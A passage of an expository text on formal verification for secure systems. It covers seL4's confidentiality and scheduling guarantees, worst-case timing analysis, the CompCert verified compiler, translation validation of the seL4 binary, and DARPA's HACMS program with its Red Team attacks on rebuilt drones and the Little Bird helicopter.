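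The result is different if P is the flight controller, because information may flow to it from the encryption component. The theorem then applies only if the two states also look the same to the encryption component, which means they have the same key. The encryption component could therefore copy the key into the command buffer without violating the theorem. The theorem does ensure that camera data can reach the flight controller only if the encryption component passes it on, but it does not show that the encryption is strong enough to protect pictures sent by radio.

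seL4's original scheduler did not preserve confidentiality. With ordinary priorities, the encryption component could stop early whenever a bit of the key was 0, and the camera component could detect that its turn came sooner. Klein and colleagues changed the kernel to divide processor time among groups of threads, now called domains, on a fixed schedule. A domain that finishes early cannot give its remaining time to another. The seL4 project notes that confidentiality holds only between domains, so the camera and encryption components need separate ones. The proof also requires drivers to check their devices regularly instead of waiting for interrupts, and it does not cover secrets that leak through precise timing.

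Until 2026, developers had to compile one fixed timetable into the kernel. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, built and verified a way to load timetables while the system runs, and seL4 15.0.0 includes it. The drone could now give the camera long turns while Linux starts up on the ground, then switch to short turns in flight so the flight controller never waits long. In August 2026, Proofcraft also completed the confidentiality proof for seL4 on 64-bit Arm processors, adding to the existing proofs of functional correctness and integrity.

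### Availability and processor time

Availability means that a component cannot deprive others of memory or processor time without authorization. Klein and colleagues argue that it follows from integrity and confidentiality, which together isolate components and so prevent them from denying each other resources. They do not prove a separate theorem for it. The argument is easy to see for memory, because programs supply the memory for any kernel objects they create. Processor time needs further work, because the integrity and confidentiality theorems do not cover how long anything takes.

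The standard version of seL4 has 256 priority levels and, within a domain, runs the highest-priority thread that is ready. If the camera had a higher priority than the flight controller, an attacker could keep the processor busy until the drone crashed. If the camera had a lower priority, it might lose pictures while the flight controller was computing.

The mixed-criticality version of seL4 (MCS), made for systems that combine critical and less critical tasks, offers a better choice. Each thread needs a scheduling context, a kernel object with a budget b and a period p, and the kernel lets the thread run for at most b microseconds in every p microseconds. Heiser's example is a control loop that needs 20 milliseconds of processor time every 100 milliseconds, alongside a network driver that may use 2 microseconds in every 10.

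Suppose the flight controller and the camera have these numbers, and the camera has the higher priority. Even if an attacker uses the camera's whole budget, the flight controller still gets 8 microseconds in every 10. Ignoring the time the kernel spends switching between them, the flight controller finishes its 20 milliseconds of work in 20/0.8 = 25 milliseconds, well before the next round begins.

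seL4 returns each used portion of a thread's budget one full period after the thread started using it, so a camera that runs from 8 to 10 microseconds has to wait until 18 to run again. If the kernel refilled the camera's budget at fixed times, 10 microseconds apart, the camera could run from 8 to 10 and again from 10 to 12, for 4 microseconds without a break.

A budget is a maximum and does not guarantee that a thread will run. Grosvenor and Walker explain that the kernel does not check whether all the budgets can fit together, so it would accept three threads with half the processor each. The designer has to check that the budgets add up to no more than the whole processor.

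Even with budgets, a compromised camera could keep sending worthless pictures until the shared encryption component had used up its own budget, which would delay the operator's commands. In the MCS version, a service can instead run on the budget of whichever client calls it, so the camera's requests would use the camera's budget. But the camera would have to wait for a reply, and the policy would have to allow information to flow from the encryption component back to the camera. The confidentiality theorem would then no longer show that the key stays hidden from the camera. The designer would have to choose between preventing the delay and keeping the confidentiality proof, or split the encryption component in two.

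In June 2026, Proofcraft completed the proof of functional correctness for MCS on RISC-V, an open processor design, and a version for 64-bit Arm is to follow. Earlier descriptions of MCS as unverified, including one in Heiser's March 2026 article, are therefore out of date. The integrity and confidentiality theorems do not yet cover MCS, so a designer cannot yet have verified budgets and the full set of security proofs in the same kernel.

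### Worst-case execution time

The kernel's own work can also delay a component. If a motion sensor raises an interrupt just after the camera component has started a long system call, the flight controller must wait until the kernel finishes the call or reaches one of its checks for interrupts. A worst-case execution time analysis calculates an upper limit on such delays. Blackham, Shi and colleagues published the first such analysis of seL4 in *Timing Analysis of a Protected Operating System Kernel* (2011).

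The analysis divides the compiled kernel into blocks of instructions that always run in sequence. For each block i, a model of the processor gives cᵢ, the largest number of cycles the block can take. A solver then finds the largest possible value of Σcᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the number of times block i runs, under the constraints that the program leaves each block as often as it enters it and that no loop exceeds its maximum number of repetitions. The result is a safe upper limit only if none of the cycle counts or loop limits is too low.

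The early results no longer apply. The kernel has changed, the analysis tool lost its maintainers, and Arm stopped publishing instruction times for a while. In *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues (2026) adapted another tool and ran it on the verified MCS kernel for 64-bit RISC-V. The solver handled about 3.1 million variables, and the whole analysis took about three hours.

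Its inputs are still placeholders, such as 3 cycles for an ordinary instruction and 10 repetitions for every loop. With these, the longest system call would take 21 million cycles, or 21 milliseconds on a 1-gigahertz processor, which is slightly more than the flight controller's whole computation. Sillitoe and colleagues treat the figure as only an order-of-magnitude estimate, partly because it includes paths the kernel can never take. They expect to have proven instruction times in early 2027. A few loops will still have no fixed limit, because they process lists whose length depends on how the designer sets up the system. Until this work is complete, nobody can guarantee that the drone's flight controller will meet its 100-millisecond deadline.

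## CompCert and other ways to trust the compiled program

The seL4 proofs described so far cover C source code and assume that the compiler translates it correctly into machine code. If the compiler makes a mistake, the kernel running on the drone may lack properties proved for its source code. Such a mistake, called a miscompilation, is hard to notice because the source code looks right and the compiler gives no warning.

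*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives an example of a compiler bug that takes a few lines of code to show. A function stores 1 in a signed variable and 255 in an unsigned one, then returns whether the first is larger. It should return 0, meaning no, but the version of the GCC compiler that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 produced code that returned 1. Su reports in *EMI Testing* that GCC 4.9 miscompiled the Linux kernel itself in 2014. Su's group found over 1,000 bugs in GCC and its rival LLVM in three years.

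Researchers have dealt with this problem in two ways. The CompCert project proved a compiler correct for every program it accepts. The seL4 team instead kept using GCC and proved that the kernel binary it produced matches the kernel's source.

### Undefined behaviour in C

Defining a correct C compiler takes care because the C standard does not give every program a meaning. Dividing by zero, writing past the end of an array and overflowing a signed integer are examples of undefined behaviour, for which the standard allows any outcome. Yang and colleagues count 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 standard.

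Compilers use this freedom to produce faster code. For example, a programmer might test whether x + 1 > x to check if adding 1 to a signed integer would overflow. Because signed overflow is undefined, a compiler may replace the test with "true", so it never detects an overflow. Yang and colleagues found that GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler all did this.

Security checks can disappear in the same way. In Google's Native Client, which ran untrusted code inside a sandbox, a routine cleanup of the source code introduced an undefined operation, a shift of a 32-bit number by 32 places. The compiler then turned one of the sandbox's safety checks into an instruction that does nothing, which the standard allows, so the fault was in the source.

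The standard also leaves some choices open, such as the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression. *Compiling avionics software with a formally verified compiler* (Blazy, 2014) gives an example with two functions that share a variable x, which starts at 0. The function f adds 1 to x, g subtracts 1 from x, and each returns the new value. If f runs first, f() + g() is 1 + 0 = 1. If g runs first, the sum is 0 + (−1) = −1. Both results are correct, so a compiler may produce code for either.

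### CompCert's chain of translations

Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute Inria first released CompCert in 2008. They wrote most of it in Rocq, and a tool translates that text into OCaml, an ordinary programming language, so that it can run. Leroy, Blazy and colleagues (2016), in *CompCert*, describe 20 passes that take a program through 11 intermediate languages. The proved part starts from a tree that represents the C program and ends with a similar representation of assembly language, the readable form of machine code. These are its main steps:

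| From | To | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert C | Clight | Function calls and assignments move out of expressions, which fixes their order |
| Clight | C#minor | Explicit conversions and address calculations replace C's types |
| C#minor | Cminor | Variables that need a memory address get a place in memory |
| Cminor | CminorSel | Operations available on the processor replace general ones |
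| CminorSel | RTL | Loops and branches become a graph of simple instructions |
| RTL | RTL | Optimisations compute constants in advance and delete useless code |
| RTL | LTL | Variables get processor registers |
| LTL | Linear | The graph becomes a list of instructions |
| Linear | Mach | Each function's working memory gets its final layout |
| Mach | Asm | Assembly instructions replace the remaining abstract ones |

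Leroy and colleagues defined mathematically what programs in each language do. For each proved pass, they used a simulation argument like the one for seL4, which relates single steps of the program before and after the pass. Fifteen such proofs combine into one for the whole chain. Within a pass, the proof follows the structure of the program. CompCert's *Context and motivations* gives the example of the expression a + b, where the proof assumes that a and b compile correctly and then shows that the addition does too. The whole proof took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of Rocq.

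Finding a good assignment of variables to registers is a difficult search. CompCert does the search with unproved code and then runs a proved checker on the result, so the team did not have to prove every algorithm. A bug in the search can make compilation fail, but the checker rejects any wrong assignment.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem concerns a program's observable behaviour, which includes its inputs and outputs, in order, and whether it finishes normally, stops with an error or runs forever. Reading or writing a device register counts as input or output if the programmer has marked the register "volatile".

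Let B(S) be the set of observable behaviours of the source program S, and B(M) the set for the compiled code M. The theorem can then be written as:

If compilation succeeds and B(S) contains no undefined behaviour, then B(M) ⊆ B(S).

The two sets can differ. If a program prints f() + g() from the earlier example, B(S) contains "print 1" and "print −1", but B(M) contains only one of them.

Blazy shows why the theorem needs its condition about undefined behaviour. A short program prints "Crash!", sets x to 1/0 and returns. Nothing uses x afterwards, so the compiler deletes the division as dead code:

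| | Source program | Compiled program |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Prints "Crash!" | Prints "Crash!" |
| Second step | Divides by zero | None |
| Ending | Error | Normal |

The only behaviour in B(S) is "print, then stop with an error", and the only one in B(M) is "print, then finish normally", so B(M) is not a subset of B(S). Without the condition, the theorem would hold only if CompCert kept every division whose result is never used, in case the divisor was zero.

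Leroy and colleagues also prove a version of the theorem for programs with undefined behaviour. The compiled program must match the source up to the error, but may do anything after that. In the division example, the result is harmless. In another example, a program writes 1 just past the end of a two-element array. The compiler may delete the write, or the write may land in unused space or overwrite the function's return address. If it overwrites the return address, the processor continues from address 1. Attackers exploit such errors to take control of programs, and CompCert's theorem does not protect against this.

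Users therefore have to show separately that their source has no undefined behaviour. The functional-correctness proof does this for seL4. For other programs, engineers can use a static analyser such as Astrée, which reports every possible run-time error in the source, along with some false alarms. If it reports nothing, the source has no undefined behaviour, and anything proved about the source's observable behaviour is also true of the compiled code.

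Running time, memory use and most writes to memory are not observable. Suppose the drone's encryption component copies its key into a local array and overwrites the array with zeros before returning. Nothing reads the zeros, so a compiler could delete that step and leave the key in memory without violating the theorem. The theorem also doesn't require compilation to succeed, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it.

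### Random testing

Yang and colleagues spent three years testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program avoids undefined behaviour and has only one correct output. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. They reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. Four of the GCC bugs and 19 of the LLVM bugs appeared even with optimisation switched off.

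CompCert also had bugs, but they were outside the proved code. Version 1.6 miscompiled −1 <= (1 && x). The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true, but the compiled code returned false. Yang and colleagues found this and five similar bugs in the unproved front end. Leroy later extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

Two other bugs came from a faulty specification. On PowerPC processors, CompCert generated an instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of memory, but the instruction's 16-bit field can express at most 32,768. The formal description of the processor omitted this limit, so the proof allowed an instruction that does not exist. The assembler, which turns assembly language into machine code, rejected it.

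Yang and colleagues then spent about six CPU-years testing the early-2011 development version of CompCert, the only compiler in the study in which they found no wrong-code errors. This is good evidence for the proof because Csmith concentrates on optimisation, where it found many of the other compilers' bugs. However, the test programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or function pointers, so the tests provide little evidence about how CompCert handles those features.

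Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1, which had a new optimisation switched on. Neither run revealed a miscompilation. With optimisation off, GCC and LLVM's C compiler, Clang, did almost as well, with one GCC error in the first run and none in the second. Regehr argued that CompCert is still useful because it produces faster code than those compilers do without optimisation, and with optimisation they would miscompile a few programs in every million. Leroy replied that Csmith had also found missing cases that made CompCert stop with an internal error. The theorem allows such failures, but they are a nuisance to users.

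### Where CompCert can still go wrong

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reviews the bugs found in CompCert and two modified versions of it. None of these bugs was in the verified parts.

Most of the bugs were in the last stage, where unproved code expands some instructions into several machine instructions and prints them as text. For some rarely used instructions that multiply and add, CompCert printed the operands in the wrong order. One modified version printed "and" instead of "nand", which gives the opposite result. A routine for copying blocks of memory mixed up registers on four types of processor, so programs compiled without errors but could copy memory incorrectly.

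Some specification mistakes had not yet caused harm. Several instructions overwrote registers that their formal descriptions left unchanged. CompCert happened not to keep lasting values in those registers. If a programmer had added an optimisation that did, CompCert could have produced wrong code even though every proof still passed.

Other bugs came from how CompCert interpreted C. In one program, the size of an array depended on which of two variables with the same name the compiler used. CompCert used the wrong one and reserved three bytes where the standard requires four. The theorem also does not cover calls between CompCert's code and code from another compiler. The two compilers might, for example, make different assumptions about the unused half of a 64-bit register that holds a 32-bit number.

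Monniaux and Boulmé worried less about the proof assistant, Rocq. Developers have found about one critical bug a year in it, but nobody is likely to trigger one by accident and so prove a false theorem about a compiler. They also found no miscompilation caused by the translation into OCaml. They argue that academics focus too much on these theoretical gaps, and recommend testing the printing code systematically and checking CompCert's description of each processor against the actual hardware.

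### Use in aircraft and power stations

Makers of critical aircraft software often switch off compiler optimisation. *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software*, by Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues, explains why Airbus did so. Engineers draw flight-control laws as diagrams, and a tool turns each symbol into a standard piece of C. Without optimisation, each symbol always compiles to much the same instructions, so engineers can check each pattern once instead of rechecking the whole program every time it changes.

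Bedin França and colleagues compiled about 3,600 files, equivalent to a complete flight-control program, with CompCert. The worst-case running time of a task fell by 10.6% on average and code size by 13.8%, mainly because CompCert kept more values in registers. The diagrams with the longest running times improved by only 3.8%, since many of them spend their time waiting for hardware.

These gains are relative to unoptimised code. Leroy and colleagues found that, on PowerPC and Arm processors, CompCert's code ran about 10% slower than code compiled with GCC at its lowest optimisation level and 20% slower than code compiled with GCC at its highest. CompCert is therefore most useful where engineers would otherwise consider optimisation too risky.

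MTU, a German engine maker, adopted CompCert for the controllers of diesel engines that drive emergency generators at nuclear power plants. New bugs kept appearing in its previous compiler, and MTU had to assess each one and sometimes change the code. Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018) report in *CompCert* that switching from the old compiler, which had run without optimisation, reduced the worst-case processor load by about 28% and the use of stack memory (working space for functions) by about 40%.

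To satisfy the nuclear software standard, MTU also had to cover what the proof leaves out. It used Astrée to rule out undefined behaviour and tested the compiler's unproved early stages with a conventional test suite. A tool called Valex compared the finished executable with CompCert's internal assembly code to catch errors in printing, assembling and linking (joining the compiled files into one program).

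In early 2026, 18 years after its first release, CompCert was qualified for a computer on the ATR 42 and ATR 72 regional airliners. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) describes this as the first time developers of critical avionics software could count the use of a compiler towards certification. AbsInt, which sells CompCert, says proofs about source code can now replace some tests of the executable. The CompCert project calls the qualification "a huge effort".

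### Checking the seL4 binary

Sewell, Myreen and Klein report in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* that they tried compiling seL4 with CompCert but were not satisfied. The seL4 proofs are in Isabelle and CompCert's are in Rocq, and the two logics are not directly compatible. The projects also define the meaning of C separately, and nobody had proved that the definitions agree, especially where kernel code deliberately breaks the rules of C. Heiser, replying to a reader of microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021), adds that CompCert makes seL4 significantly slower and that industry prefers GCC.

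Sewell and colleagues therefore used translation validation, which checks after each compilation that the binary matches the source. They convert the Isabelle version of the C code, the same one used in the functional-correctness proof, into a graph of simple operations. Separately, a decompiler uses a detailed formal model of Arm processors to turn the binary into mathematical functions, and proves that each function describes the machine code correctly. Another tool converts these functions into the same kind of graph.

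The tool then compares the graphs one function at a time using SMT solvers, programs that search for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. A solver searches for inputs on which the C function and the machine code give different results. If it proves there are none, the two match.

One of their examples is a function that averages two unsigned numbers, i and j, by computing (i + j)/2. GCC compiles it to three instructions, which add the numbers, shift the sum right by one bit and return. The solver checks whether (i + j)/2 can ever differ from i + j shifted right by one bit. It cannot, so the function passes. However, this is the faulty averaging routine from the first section, whose sum can wrap round to a small number. The binary reproduces that error, which only a proof about the source would reveal.

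Loops need more work because a solver cannot follow an unlimited number of repetitions. If a loop can repeat only a few times, the tool checks each repetition separately. Otherwise, it looks for a relation between the variables in the two versions and proves by induction that the relation holds on every repetition. The first plausible relation worked for 33 of the kernel's 43 loops, while the hardest loop took 84 attempts.

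Sewell and colleagues ran the check on seL4 at two of GCC's optimisation levels:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of functions | 260 | 225 |
| Proved to match | 234 | 145 |
| Proof failed | 0 | 18 |
| Could not be handled | 26 | 62 |
| Time for the comparison | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

At level 1, the proofs cover every function in the original functional-correctness proof. That proof also left out the remaining 26 functions, most of which control hardware directly. Most of the failures at level 2 occurred because GCC had rearranged a loop so much that the tool could not relate the two versions, and the failures do not indicate compiler bugs. Level 2 is seL4's normal setting, and using level 1 makes system calls 15–20% slower.

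The check found no errors in GCC. C compilers may assume that pointers to different types never point to the same memory. seL4's routine for clearing memory breaks this rule, so GCC could in principle have compiled it wrongly, but the proof shows that it did not do so in this binary. In a 2017 doctoral thesis, Sewell presents this ability to handle rule-breaking code as a strength of translation validation.

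Researchers later built a version for 64-bit RISC-V processors, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proving compilation correctness*. But the tools need maintenance whenever the kernel or compiler changes. Spinale's *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story* (2025) lists catching up with newer versions of seL4 and GCC as unfinished work. Support for 64-bit Arm was still a goal in September 2025. If the drone has a 64-bit Arm processor, its designer can use the new confidentiality proof for the source code but still has to trust the compiler.

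### What each method leaves trusted

The two methods leave different things to trust:

| | CompCert | Translation validation of seL4 |
|---|---|---|
| What the result covers | Every program that compiles | One binary |
| Reading the C source | Partly trusted | Need not be trusted |
| Definition of C | Must agree with the one used to verify the source | Same definition in both proofs |
| Optimisation | Proved | Checked |
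| Assembler and linker | Trusted, unless Valex checks them | Checked |
| Model of the processor | Trusted | Trusted |
| Other software | Rocq, the translation into OCaml, the OCaml compiler | Isabelle, the decompiler's proof assistant, SMT solvers, conversion tools |

Sewell and colleagues do not have to trust the C parser because both sets of proofs use its output. If the parser misread a line, the source proof would be about the misread version, and the binary would fail the check unless it matched that version too.

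In exchange, they have to trust the SMT solvers, which are large programs and can have bugs, and some unproved steps in the conversion between formats. *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014) describes work towards repeating the result with more dependable tools.

CompCert is more convenient for software that changes often, since a new version only needs to be recompiled. With translation validation, any change to the source or compiler can produce code that the tool cannot match to the source. This risk is easier to accept for a small kernel than for a large application.

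CakeML, a verified compiler for a functional language of the same name, produces machine code directly, so it does not rely on an outside assembler as CompCert does. It still depends on a correct description of the processor, and Monniaux and Boulmé note that it once had a problem with oversized numbers in instructions, much like CompCert's on PowerPC. CakeML programs also rely on automatic memory management, which makes the language a poor choice for a kernel like seL4.

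## HACMS: verified software on unmanned vehicles, tested by attackers

seL4 and CompCert showed that people could prove useful system software correct, but neither project tested whether such software would keep attackers out of a whole vehicle. DARPA's HACMS program did. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), who managed the program, write in *The HACMS program* that the existence of seL4 and CompCert was crucial to DARPA's decision to fund it. Researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles using formal methods, the family of mathematical techniques that includes formal verification. DARPA also hired professional attackers, called the Red Team, to try to break into the vehicles before and after the work.

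### Teams, vehicles and rules

HACMS began in August 2012 and ended in April 2017 with a demonstration in Virginia. It had three 18-month phases, and at the end of each the researchers handed working vehicles to the Red Team.

According to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, the aircraft project had a budget of 18 million US dollars. Rockwell Collins, an avionics company, led the project's Air Team and built tools for analysing designs with the University of Minnesota. Galois, a research company, created programming languages for the flight software. Trustworthy Systems, the Australian group behind seL4, supplied operating systems, and Boeing supplied a helicopter. Draper Laboratory, a non-profit engineering company, led the Red Team and wrote its final report, *The Fracture Project* (2017). AIS, a security company, did most of the attacking, and Oxford University worked on tools that search for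 flaws mathematically.

The Air Team worked on two aircraft. One was a commercial quadcopter with open-source software, which the researchers rebuilt and named the SMACCMcopter. The other was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself but also has room for pilots. Only Boeing's engineers had access to Little Bird, so the researchers developed their tools on the quadcopter, which all of them could work on. Boeing's engineers then applied the tools to the helicopter.

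Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins told Avionics Magazine (2016) that the overall goal was to bring the technology to full-size passenger aircraft. From the second phase on, the quadcopter carried two computers, more than it needed, because Little Bird had two. The flight computer kept the quadcopter stable, and the mission computer communicated with the ground and directed the route.

A separate Ground Team, led by the research company HRL, worked on a US Army robot called the GVR-Bot and a self-driving version of the Army's Heavy Equipment Transporter, a large truck. The team's tools were meant to let engineers without training in formal methods combine highly assured software with ordinary software.

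HACMS assumed that attackers knew everything about a vehicle's design and source code but could not touch the vehicle. Fisher and colleagues focused on remote attacks because one attacker can launch them at many vehicles at once. They also assumed that the hardware was correct.

Cofer, Gacek and colleagues describe the Air Team's requirements in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*. For example, the aircraft had to execute only well-formed commands from the ground station and follow a set procedure if the radio link failed. The team did not try to stop an authorized operator from crashing the aircraft, because a military operator might have a reason to do so. It also did not promise that every command would arrive, because anyone can jam a radio.

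### An architecture model with contracts

The Air Team began by modelling the whole system in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL). The model describes the processors, memory, data links and programs, and shows which programs exchange data and when each one runs. It leaves out how the programs work inside, which makes a large system practical to analyse.

The engineers then wrote a contract for each component. A contract consists of an assumption about the component's surroundings and a guarantee about what the component will do if the assumption holds. The system as a whole has a contract too. Let A and G be the system's assumption and guarantee, and let Aᵢ and Gᵢ be those of component i. In outline, a tool called AGREE tries to prove that:

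- A and the components' guarantees together imply every Aᵢ; and
- A and the components' guarantees together imply G.

Components often depend on each other, so AGREE uses induction over time, proving what the components will do next from what they have done so far.

Suppose the contract for a drone's mission computer guarantees that it will never request an altitude above 150 metres, while the flight computer's contract assumes that no request will exceed 120 metres. The assumption does not follow from the guarantee, so AGREE produces a counterexample, such as a request for 130 metres. An engineer can fix the mismatch before anyone writes either program, because the check uses only the contracts.

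A component may contain smaller components, and AGREE can repeat the check at each level. At the lowest level, someone must show by other means that each program fulfils its contract. Cofer and colleagues accept testing for this, so a proof that the contracts fit together may still rest on programs that nobody has proved correct.

The team used AGREE on the protocol that Little Bird shares with its ground stations. Any ground station that follows the protocol can control any aircraft that also follows it, but stations have different levels of authority. One might be allowed to point the camera and another to change the route. The team verified in the model that the aircraft never acts on a message from a station that lacks the necessary authority.

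Some claims are hard to express as contracts. For these, the team used the Resolute tool to build an assurance case, a structured argument that supports each claim with smaller claims or evidence. One claim was that the aircraft executes only unmodified commands from the ground station. This claim depends on the encryption being correct and on every command passing through the decryption component before anything executes it. Resolute can check the commands' route by following the connections in the AADL model, but evidence that the encryption is correct has to come from elsewhere. If an engineer later connected a maintenance port directly to the flight computer, the route check would fail.

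### Ivory and Tower

A sound architecture does not help much if an attacker can take over the one component that checks every command. Galois therefore created Ivory, a restricted language embedded in Haskell that compiles to C but prevents the memory errors common in C programs.

In Ivory, arrays have fixed lengths, pointers can never be null, and programs can't do arithmetic on pointers or request memory from a heap. A programmer can convert an 8-bit number to a 16-bit one directly, but must supply a default value for the reverse conversion in case the number doesn't fit. Programmers can make up for some of these restrictions by using Haskell to generate repetitive code. For example, the SMACCMcopter estimates its motion with Kalman filters, which combine noisy sensor readings. Its programmers described the filters as matrix operations, and Ivory produced C code nearly identical to what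 a careful programmer would write by hand.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2018) point out in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that Ivory does not by itself provide high assurance of functional correctness. A memory-safe Ivory program can still turn the aircraft left instead of right.

Tower extends Ivory to programs with several tasks. The programmer describes the tasks and their connections, and Tower generates an AADL model for the analysis tools and the C code that links the tasks. Because the model and the code come from the same description, they are more likely to stay consistent as the software changes.

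Tower is supposed to prevent deadlocks, in which tasks wait for each other forever, and race conditions, in which the result depends on which task runs first. Draper's researchers checked a mathematical model of Tower and found that it prevented both for the numbers of threads and variables in some example programs, but they did not prove this for all Tower programs. They also proved that one complete program, written by Galois, behaved as specified. That program made two lights blink and was far simpler than a flight controller.

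### Operating systems and the final build

Both mission computers ran seL4, which kept the camera software apart from the components that handled commands. The flight computers, by contrast, had to finish each control task on time and had more limited or older hardware.

The SMACCMcopter's flight computer ran eChronos, a small real-time operating system from Trustworthy Systems. Cofer and colleagues call eChronos formally verified, but its verification was narrower than seL4's. Trustworthy Systems reports proving certain properties of the code by model checking, in which a program searches the possible states of a system. eChronos is for small processors without memory protection, where hardware does not stop one task from overwriting another. Isolation between tasks therefore depends heavily on the tasks being memory-safe, which Ivory provides.

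The hardware in Little Bird's flight computer required VxWorks, a commercial operating system without such proofs. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the flight computer communicated with the outside world only through the mission computer.

A tool called Trusted Build then generated the final software image from the AADL model and the components' code. It set each task's priority and schedule and wrote the code that passes messages between tasks. Automating this work avoids many mistakes, because such a system, when running, contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and a single wrong capability could open a channel that the architecture forbids.

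Most of Trusted Build was unverified. The strongest proofs at this stage concerned CAmkES, a platform for building seL4 systems from components. CAmkES can generate a proof that the capabilities it assigns allow the same connections between components as the architecture description. It can also prove that calling a function in another component gives the same result as calling it locally. By 2018, Klein and colleagues had demonstrated the whole process for only one type of connection.

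### Retrofitting Little Bird

The researchers working on the quadcopter could replace nearly all its software. That was not realistic for Little Bird, whose mission computer ran 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux and whose flight computer ran another 20,000 lines of C. Boeing's engineers instead changed the system in stages, which the program's managers compared to strengthening an old building against earthquakes.

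The engineers first moved the existing mission software and Linux into a virtual machine on seL4. Klein and colleagues stress that this step adds no security, because an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine still controls all the same software. But the step does let engineers change one part at a time while the helicopter keeps working.

Next, they divided the software among several virtual machines and allowed only the communication that each needed. In a simplified version of the design, one virtual machine talks to the ground station, another handles navigation by camera, and a small separate component gives both access to the network. Finer divisions contain an attacker better, but they take more engineering work and slow communication.

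The engineers then rewrote the most important parts to run directly on seL4, without Linux, so an attacker had much less code to exploit. They left the camera software in its virtual machine because the benefit of rewriting it didn't justify the effort. In the last phase, they also rewrote parts of the flight computer's software, including the outer control loop, which steers the helicopter along its route.

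The finished helicopter contained a mixture of proved, safer and ordinary code:

| Part of Little Bird | How engineers built it | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Mission computer's kernel | seL4 | Proofs, where they cover the processor |
| Geofence and detector for being on the ground | New high-assurance code | Proof of functional correctness |
| Communication, encryption and mission manager | Ivory | Memory safety |
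| Outer control loop, flight computer's input and output | Ivory | Memory safety |
| Links between components | Generated from the model | Proofs for some of the links |
| Network component | Ordinary C | Encryption of the messages it carries |
| VxWorks and remaining flight software | Existing code | Position behind the mission computer |
| Camera and data-logging software | Existing code on Linux | Separate virtual machines |

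The geofence is a monitor that overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. Some code, such as the network component, can remain unverified. An attacker who took over that component could alter or inject messages, but the encryption component would reject them, assuming the encryption is sound.

Little Bird flew with seL4 in July 2015, and Fisher and colleagues write that its flight tests took place 18 months earlier than planned. The safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

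### Attacks on the original vehicles

The Red Team first attacked the unmodified research vehicles, with six weeks of unrestricted access and all the source code and documents. By February 2013, it had taken control of them. It connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the quadcopter. Fisher and colleagues did not find this surprising, since the manufacturer probably cared more about ensuring somebody could always control the aircraft than about keeping strangers out.

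Boeing's engineers had been confident that Little Bird was immune to attack, according to DARPA. The Red Team compromised it within an hour by exploiting configuration and memory errors involving third-party components. The attackers reached the flight computer from the mission computer and could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

### Attacks on the rebuilt vehicles

The Red Team received the first rebuilt quadcopter about 16 months into the program. It again had six weeks and full access to the source code, but could attack only by radio. It did not get in. By then, the Air Team had proved that the software was memory-safe, that it would discard any unauthenticated or malformed message, and that the motor controller would eventually act on every valid message that reached the aircraft. seL4 was not yet on board, and the new software supported only about 80% of the original's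 GPS waypoint navigation.

In the next test, in 2015, the Red Team attacked both aircraft, which now had seL4 on their mission computers, and failed to break in remotely. The researchers then gave the attackers administrator access to the Linux virtual machine that ran the camera software, so they could run any code there. In six weeks, the attackers could not escape from the virtual machine or disrupt either aircraft's flight. During one flight, they attacked from inside the quadcopter and destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

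In 2017, the researchers demonstrated the same attacks on insecure and rebuilt versions of the aircraft. McKenna (2017) describes the routes in *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*:

| | Quadcopter | Little Bird |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Unprotected Wi-Fi link to the camera's Linux virtual machine | Infected device in the USB port used for recording flight data |
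| Next step | Memory error gives access to the encryption keys | Virus spreads from the data-logging software to the camera controls |
| Result before the rebuild | Attackers replace the keys and take over the aircraft | Camera folds away and the crew has to abandon the mission |
| Result after the rebuild | Attackers can disrupt only the camera | Virus stays in the data-logging software |

The attack on Little Bird took place during a flight in Arizona in February 2017. In addition to the USB attack, malicious camera software tried to reroute the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. The rebuilt software blocked both attacks. The USB attack went beyond the program's original rules because somebody has to plug the device in, and it represented a dishonest or careless maintenance worker.

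DARPA writes that it was so confident in the software that it risked the lives of two test pilots. Klein and colleagues mention one safety pilot, who did not touch the controls. The danger was probably smaller than DARPA's account suggests, because the safety pilot could switch off the autonomous functions and fly the helicopter by hand. The test still showed that the protection worked on a full-size aircraft in flight.

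In August 2021, DARPA took the SMACCMcopter to DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas, and for the first time invited anyone to attack it. DARPA's Ray Richards said in Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* that nobody succeeded. Gernot Heiser (2021) told seL4's mailing list that the kernel had defeated the hackers "comprehensively", but did not say how many people tried or for how long. People at a convention have far less time than the Red Team had, so the event adds little to the earlier results.

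### Vulnerabilities that remained

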